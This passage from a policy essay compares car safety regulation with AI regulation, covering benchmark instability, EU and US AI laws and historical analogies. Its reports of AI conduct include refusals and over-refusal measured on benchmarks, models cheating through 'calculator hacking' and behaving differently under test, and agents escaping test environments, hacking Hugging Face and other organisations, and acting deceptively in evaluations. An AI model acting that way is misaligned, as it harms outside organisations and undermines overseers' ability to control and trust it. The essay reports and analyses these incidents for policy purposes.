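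Legislators can also pass the main law and leave the details to officials. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) describes how the European Commission would have to write more than a dozen detailed acts and guidelines under the new law, and could adapt the law's thresholds for general-purpose models. This left companies unsure exactly what the coming rules would require. Parson supports such flexible rules for poorly understood risks. He admits that they move power from elected legislators to experts, which makes decisions faster and better informed but harder for voters to challenge.

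### Three cases outside the car industry

Britain limited embryo research before scientists could reach the limit. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. At about that point an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, and normally can no longer split into twins. When the law passed, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. In 2016 two research teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

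For its first 25 years the limit barely restricted research, because nobody could do what it prohibited. No company or laboratory depended on later embryos, so few people had a reason to fight it. This is the easy period in Collingridge's dilemma, and Parliament used it well. The limit began to restrict research more once scientists could cross it, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days. Scientists have also learned to make embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the 1990 law didn't anticipate.

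The 14-day limit is a weaker guide to safety rules because it settled a moral disagreement, which didn't require Parliament to predict an accident rate or design a safeguard. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on an activity that people consider wrong in itself or too dangerous to try, rather than a technical standard for making it safe.

The United States did the opposite with commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the design or operation of spacecraft to protect the people on board, unless a feature had caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Passengers would fly at their own risk after the company explained the dangers. The FAA could still protect people on the ground. Congress wanted companies to gain experience before officials wrote standards, and it set the ban to expire in 2012.

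The experience came much more slowly than Congress expected. Blue Origin, one of the companies the law was meant to help, didn't fly its first paying customer until July 2021, more than eight years after the original expiry date. Congress kept extending the ban, and in 2024 it moved the date to January 2028. A fixed expiry date made little sense when the missing information depended on flights, and Congress could have tied the ban's expiry to a number of passenger flights instead.

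Some dangers of commercial spaceflight could be understood without experience of carrying passengers. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked part of the tail too early, and he died. Investigators criticised the builder for failing to guard against a single human error, a danger aircraft designers had understood for decades. Still, waiting to write rules was easier to defend for spaceflight than it would be for many AI systems, because the passengers were few and had agreed to the risk, whereas an AI agent that attacks a hospital endangers patients who have not.

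The 1995 ban on blinding lasers dealt with a known danger before it became common. Governments adopted a treaty protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing lasers that could do this, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but no army had used such weapons on a large scale. The protocol came into force in 1998, and blinding lasers have not become a standard weapon.

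Negotiators could ban blinding lasers before thousands of soldiers lost their sight, because doctors already knew what a strong laser does to an eye. The ban was also narrow enough that armies could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable cameras, so they gave up little. That makes it harder to know how much the ban achieved, since armies might have had little interest in blinding lasers anyway. A similar ban would be easier to write for an AI weapon with one purpose than for a general model that can do both harmless and dangerous work.

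Three cases cannot show how often early rules succeed. People remember the embryo limit and the laser ban partly because those rules were early and lasted, while early rules that failed or that legislators quietly repealed are harder to find. If a rule stops a useful technology completely, people may have no evidence of what they lost. Waiting can also turn out well without anyone noticing, because a feared accident that never happens doesn't make the news. Advocates on either side can therefore usually find a case that supports them. A fairer test would start with every safety rule proposed for new technologies in, say, 1985, including those that governments rejected, and follow each technology for the next 40 years.

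## Where car safety and AI safety differ

A difference between cars and AI matters only if it undermines the similarity that an argument relies on. The seat-belt comparison relies on a known protection reducing harm whether or not more advanced machines ever arrive. Some differences weaken this similarity and others strengthen it. Several distinguish AI from seat belts but not from driverless cars.

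### What carries over

Legislators have records of harm from both cars and AI systems. In both industries, the manufacturer makes most of the decisions that affect safety. A driver in 1960 could not redesign a steering column, and a clinic that pays for a chatbot cannot retrain the model behind it. The comparison is less exact for AI because more companies are involved. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is shared among the developer of a model, the companies that build applications on it, the organisations that deploy them and the users. If the clinic's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, any of them might be at fault.

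Cars and AI systems can both harm people who never chose to use them. Cars hit pedestrians, and image generators let someone put a stranger's face into a sexual picture. Many AI rules protect these people, which makes them easier to justify than seat-belt laws. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so opponents could argue that wearing it should be that person's choice. Brakes and headlights are a closer parallel because they also protect other people.

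Companies have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others, and competition can make this worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful one. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. American carmakers did not put three-point front belts in all their cars until NHTSA required it.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

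A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at 50 km/h, because its structure has only a quarter as much energy to absorb. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) uses a similar example to question safety rules based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI. Engineers know which physical quantities determine the outcome of a crash, but nobody knows which features of a request determine how a model will answer it. A model that passes a test may therefore still fail on a nearly identical question.

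They tested this with 160 dangerous requests, ten from each of 16 categories of a benchmark called AIR-Bench. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing details such as the surrounding instructions or capitalization but not what it asked for, and gave every version to 11 models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by 20. Five points is eight requests out of 160, and the best and worst of 20 scores may differ somewhat by chance, so the smaller ranges are weak evidence, but chance is much less likely to explain a range of 20 points.

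All 11 were open-weight models with no more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger models might have been steadier. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five others, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model 370 harmful requests in five forms, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. The models' average rate of unsafe answers was between 8 and 13 percent for every form, but different requests got unsafe answers in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9 percent of the original requests and to a smaller percentage in each of the other forms, yet 27.8 percent of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form. The equivalent for cars would be if repainting a batch did not increase the number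 that failed a crash test but changed which cars failed.

Zhou and colleagues also gave two of the models the original wording five times. This never turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, so random variation does not explain the result for those two models. Responses to harmless requests were about as unstable. Depending on the model, 6 to 18 percent of these requests were answered in their original form but refused in some other form.

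Scoring can be unstable too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. Claude judged 13.3 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one set and 37.5 percent under another. DeepSeek V3 still had the highest rate of the six models under all 12 sets, so the scores do contain information. Most of the instability came from requests about copyright, where people might also disagree about what counts as harm. For requests about chemical and biological dangers, the rate varied by only 4.3 percentage points.

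Some AI behaviour changes less with wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models deal with a living being before an object in an emergency, and reports no reliable change in four models' answers when 262 questions were each reworded once.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Developers often report how many requests a model refuses, but *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology requests, shows that this figure can be misleading. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests but scored close to zero on Youden's J, which is usually the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refused 90 percent of both would look very cautious but score zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but scored higher.

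Car tests have had similar failures. Early air bags passed the federal crash test but killed children in crashes at fairly low speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers could find and fix the fault in the air bags, but according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a particular request leads an AI model to a particular answer. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to behave differently in tests, whereas an AI model may do so without anyone having planned it.

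Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads, and OpenAI has tried something similar. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in these simulations as in ordinary use.

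The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which was found in 35.2. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate as running the simulation, which helped mainly where behaviour had changed. The method also needs a similar model that people already use, so it suits the next chatbot better than a radically new system. Its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000 replies. In a service with 100 million daily replies, misbehaviour just below that rate would happen nearly 3,000 times a day.

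Driverless cars have the same problem, because they run on AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA explains that a self-driving car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no obvious reason. Waymo has a good safety record despite such difficulties, but researchers could establish this only by counting crashes over millions of miles.

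The difference in testing therefore weakens any rule, for present or future AI, that lets a company release a model because it passed a fixed test. It matters much less for rules that require incident reports or human review. Stanovsky and colleagues want a person to oversee AI in high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, with audits of real decisions instead of test scores, and warnings on less risky products. They acknowledge that human reviewers could end up approving decisions without really checking them. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, for example by getting it to produce working bomb instructions, but a model that refuses a thousand times may still be able to produce them.

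### One use or many

NHTSA can design a crash test because nearly everyone uses a car to travel on roads. People may use a general-purpose model to draft letters, answer medical questions and write software, and nobody can test every use in advance. Companies that adapt a model can also change how safe it is. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly on benchmarks to the more reliable versions.

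This difference is a reason to write rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, where regulators have some idea of what counts as a good result. It also makes the seat belt a poor general model for AI protections, since no single device could suit every use.

Many products now depend on a few AI models, so one fault can affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. The car industry has had this problem with shared parts. Takata supplied defective air-bag inflators to 19 carmakers, and American recalls covered about 67 million of them. No carmaker could have solved that problem alone. Similarly, if a widely used model has a fault, its developer is usually the only company that can correct it everywhere, so rules for particular uses are not enough.

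People also misuse cars, for example to flee bank robberies, but safety standards don't require carmakers to prevent this. The law punishes the driver instead. Relying on punishment is reasonable when one driver can hurt only a limited number of people, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Seat belts protect people in accidents, so their history offers little guidance on deliberate misuse.

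### Where present AI ends

A driverless taxi has sensors and computers that most cars lack, but most rules about brakes and crash protection still make sense for it because it is still a car. Regulators can add rules for the driving system without reconsidering the rest.

Future AI may be a model that people already use, with more training or even without it. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers now get large improvements by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model could therefore become much more capable while the computing power used to train it, which several laws measure, stays the same.

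Suppose legislators start work in 2024 on a bill that covers only models more capable than any then available, and the law takes effect in 2027. By then many ordinary products may exceed that level, so a law meant for future AI would apply to present AI. The legislators could instead set the level relative to the best model of the day, but then the law would stop covering last year's most dangerous model once a better one appeared, even though the older model would be no less dangerous. Such abilities also spread quickly. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

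This weakens the seat-belt comparison, which treats present and future AI as two separate products. It weakens the case for selective regulation even more, because a rule that covers only present or only future AI needs a stable line between them. A rule based on what a system can do avoids part of the problem, as long as someone retests the system after each major change.

### Changing systems already in use

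Adding belts to old cars would have meant working on millions of vehicles one at a time. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, can change it for every user overnight. A rule could therefore reach many AI systems already in use far more easily than seat-belt standards could have reached old cars, which makes the case for regulating present AI stronger than the comparison suggests. However, such changes can disrupt businesses that have built products on the model.

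Quick changes also mean that a test result can soon be out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. A chatbot approved in January might behave differently in March, whereas a car's frame is much the same several years after its crash test.

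The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once people have downloaded it. It can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. Websites can remove the old version, which stops many casual users, but determined users can still find or keep copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes model risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after such a release, and adds that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. By contrast, an old car without seat belts eventually wears out, and nobody can copy it for free.

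For open-weight models, the most important rules have to apply before release. One option is to require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences that developers add after training, though it may remove useful abilities.

### Harm before a product goes on sale

Seat-belt standards apply to finished cars, and carmakers crash their prototypes in closed facilities with dummies inside. But in 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' systems while developers were still testing the models. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July used several OpenAI models, including one unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

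The disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, about one for every 47,000 runs, in which its models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises with fictional scenarios. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. The earliest incidents had happened in April. Anthropic said that safety testing of a model comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That uncertainty is a good reason to test models, and also a reason to contain the tests better.

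The problem also appeared outside the companies' own tests. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

The seat-belt comparison treats AI as a finished product, which makes such incidents easy to overlook. The incidents involved both released and unreleased models, so a rule for only present or only future AI would have covered only some of the models responsible.

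New bills can have a similar gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report serious events only if they happened outside "structured testing". The requirement would therefore probably not have covered the break-in. The draft dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

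Driverless cars are again a closer parallel than seat belts. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, when the company had no driverless service to sell. California requires a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads as well as to carry paying passengers. A permit for testing AI agents with dangerous abilities could similarly require the developer to show that the test environment is secure and that someone will notice if an agent leaves it.

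### The worst case

A car crash rarely kills more than a few people. Crashes are common, so the annual toll is high, but regulators also get a steady supply of evidence. Suppose one technology kills 40,000 people a year in separate accidents, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 4 billion. Both have an expected toll of 40,000 deaths a year. Regulators could measure the first danger within months and learn which protections reduce it. They would probably see no deaths from the second until the disaster.

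If some AI systems could cause human extinction, the history of seat belts is a poor guide to regulating them. NHTSA could count the lives that belts saved and correct its mistakes with air bags, but a government cannot learn from human extinction. This difference supports setting rules for systems that might cause a catastrophe before any harm occurs. The harms of hiring software, like car crashes, are frequent enough to study, so the difference gives no reason to leave that software to general law. The argument for early rules depends on a catastrophe being reasonably likely, which Yann LeCun and others deny.

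### Nuclear power and medicines

People who worry most about catastrophe often compare AI to nuclear technology rather than to cars. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this analogy. The comparison draws attention to the scale of the possible harm and to the principle that a company should prove its activity safe. Modern nuclear rules, for example, require developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits.

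In one of the works, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite its heavy security. He infers that rival AI developers would also stay close behind the leader. A developer that postponed safety research until just before it built a very powerful system would then have little time for it.

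But a reactor has one main purpose and needs physical fuel that inspectors can track. AI is software with many uses, and private companies lead its development. Some researchers suggest controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium, but once a model is published, it can spread without any more chips for training. Nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. Hatz argues that such differences can be useful, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to use the analogy to find and discard ideas, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear policy would work for AI.

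Medicines offer a better parallel for testing. An American company generally has to submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration before giving a new drug to the first volunteer, so the law applies well before the drug is on sale. Later trials use people who resemble the eventual patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one case. But a hosted model can change every week, while a drug's composition stays the same after approval. A drug's side effects also fall mainly on the people who take it, whereas in 2026 AI agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part in a trial.

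| | Cars | Nuclear reactors | Medicines | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Transport | Electricity | Treating particular illnesses | Many kinds of work |
| Fixing a fault after release | Repair each car | Shut down or repair the plant | Stop sales or change the instructions | Update a hosted model; downloaded copies remain |
| People at risk in tests | Few, except in road tests | Workers and neighbours | Volunteers | Outsiders, if an agent escapes |
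| Worst single accident | Usually a few deaths | A contaminated region | Thousands of injured patients | Disputed, possibly extinction |

The industry chosen for an analogy can largely determine the conclusion. Someone who compares AI to nuclear reactors is likely to propose licences, while someone who compares it to ordinary cars is likely to propose product standards. One way to check for this is to see whether a proposal still follows when AI is compared to a different industry. American law requires a government agency to approve reactors and new medicines before use, but it lets carmakers certify their own cars, so the three analogies support conflicting rules for approving AI models. Companies in all three industries have to report certain accidents or injuries to regulators, so the case for incident reporting depends much less on the choice of analogy.

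## Whether current laws exempt existing AI

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois applies only to future AI, although the seat-belt comparison assumes that such laws do. Some exempt older systems, but many of their rules also cover products already on sale. The European Union has the broadest exemption, which covers some of the software critics worry about most, such as programs that sort job applications.

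### Older systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending and marking exams. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models. The parts start on different dates, and Article 111 contains the transitional exemptions, the clauses that spare products already on the market. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text, which treats older products like this:

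| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Any system used for a banned practice | Any date | No exemption |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems | The date the high-risk rules start | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
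| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Only private high-risk systems have an exemption with no end date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, widened that exemption by delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators said that the technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Because the exemption depends on the start date, the delay gave companies 16 more months to launch hiring software that the rules will not cover.

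The omnibus also clarified that the exemption applies to a design rather than to each copy. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to new customers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. American seat-belt law, by contrast, required belts in every car built after the deadline, even if the manufacturer had been making the same model for years.

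A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The Act does not define the phrase, but one of its original recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) equates it with "substantial modification", which means a change that the developer did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt software because it never had such an assessment. Replacing the model that ranks applicants would probably count, and fixing a typo in the menu would not. Regular retraining on recent applications is harder to classify.

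Few companies leave software untouched for years, so the exemption will probably shrink by itself. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid improvements. American clean-air law similarly exempted old power stations until their owners made major changes, and some owners kept outdated plants running for decades.

The omnibus dealt with one existing harm much more quickly. It banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it, and has no exemption for older systems. It covers systems built to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

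### General-purpose models and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce severe dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the EU regulates new models more strictly than old ones.

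Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* noted that the European Commission could not at first fine developers that broke these rules. The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first major case under the AI Act may concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to these incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)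 includes the clause they rely on, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release.

The lawyers' argument is weaker for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because some of the models involved were already on the market. The Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and Commission guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. That requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the research clause is broad. It doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an agent that escapes by accident. No court has settled the question.

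### State laws on frontier models

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American safety law for frontier AI. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

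SB 53 does not exempt models released before it took effect. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that applies to all its frontier models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models. Only the transparency report, which covers matters such as a model's intended uses and risk assessments, is limited to new or substantially modified models.

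New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require outside audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
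|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Large developers must file a statement to operate | No | Yes | Yes |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A large developer will therefore have to file a statement to keep an old frontier model running there, much as the owner of an old car has to keep it registered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws apply to practically every major frontier developer in the world, because people in those states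 can use their models.

These laws apply to AI based on its power and the size of the harm it could cause. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. They therefore don't cover biased hiring software. Even the break-ins of 2026 might not count as critical safety incidents. An incident that hurts nobody and does little damage generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

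California's legislators knew the threshold might miss some risks. They wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions.

### Laws on AI in everyday use

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and some cover ordinary products. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three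 hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the state can enforce SB 53.

SB 243 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it applies to whoever offers the chatbot now, regardless of when it was first released. A similar New York law has applied since November 2025. Both laws are close to what the critics in this debate want, which is a binding rule on present AI aimed at a harm that has already happened.

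Another California law requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to CalMatters, it covers generative AI released since 1 January 2022, so legislators included products that were almost four years old when the requirement began.

For hiring software, the best-known American example is a New York City law that the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools of any age because it regulates employers' use of them. But it has worked poorly, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether their software was important enough to be covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18.

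### Federal promises and general law

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier systems. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies complained to President Trump that the government had kept the framework confidential.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety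 teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

Missing these deadlines carries no penalty, although a company that falsely told the public it had met them might break the law against deceptive business practices. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

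The federal government has put more effort into limiting state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) records a later proposal for federal law to override state AI laws, which had not become law by July 2026. If Congress passed it without equivalent protections, much existing AI would lose its AI-specific rules, including some that people already rely on.

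General law would still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive products, and civil rights law prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not employers use software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. The case shows that general law can reach hiring software, but slowly. General law also depends on enforcement, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group, which is how biased software usually discriminates.

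### A chatbot released in 2024

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion released a text chatbot in 2024 and has not changed it since. The company trained the underlying model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the European threshold for systemic risk and half the American threshold for a frontier model. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and many people use it for company. In December 2026 its main AI-specific duties are:

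| Duty | Place | Applies to this chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | EU | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | EU | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Document the model and reduce systemic risks | EU | From 2 August 2027 |
| Publish information about training data | California | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Follow the rules for companion chatbots | California | Since 1 January 2026 |
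| Follow the rules for companion chatbots | New York | Since 5 November 2025 |
| Follow a frontier safety framework and report incidents | California, New York | No, because the model is below the threshold |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell users. The duty to mark text in effect requires a retrofit, which American law never did for seat belts. Unless the company built in such a mark in 2024, it can no longer offer the chatbot in Europe unchanged. It might not have to retrain the model, since separate software can mark the text afterwards.

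If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations instead, California's SB 53 would already apply. The company would have to include the chatbot's model in its safety framework and report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a transparency report, because it released the model before the law took effect and never modified it. From 1 January 2027, it would also need a statement on file with New York State to keep operating the model there. Few if any models released in 2024 were that large.

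The same system would face fewer special rules if the company had designed and sold it in 2024 to rank job applicants rather than as a companion, even though it could then stop people from getting jobs. Europe's high-risk rules would not apply to private employers' use of it unless someone significantly changed its design after 2 December 2027. California's and New York's companion rules would not apply either. New York City would require an audit, but only from employers in the city.

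### Age, power and use

Very little current law regulates only future AI. By 2026, several models on the market had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the state frontier laws regulate present AI, though only the most powerful models.

Europe's exemption for high-risk systems favours existing products, but not in the way the seat-belt comparison suggests. It separates old and new versions of the same kind of product, so a hiring program launched in 2028 will have to meet the requirements even if it is no more capable than an exempt one from 2024.

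The comparison describes most American states better. Where a state has no law on hiring software, both this year's version and next year's fall under general law alone, while the developers of the most powerful models must follow other states' safety laws and have an accord with the White House. States without a hiring law did not choose this combination, which arose because a few large states, such as California, wrote rules that change what frontier developers do for users everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard". Local rules on hiring software have less effect elsewhere, and a New York City audit of an employer's software does little for an applicant in Ohio.

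Europe and California also treat unreleased models differently. If the lawyers are right about the research clause, a developer could test a dangerous new model in Europe with few duties under the AI Act until release. California's law applies before release, requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using frontier models inside the company and to send the state a summary, normally every three months.
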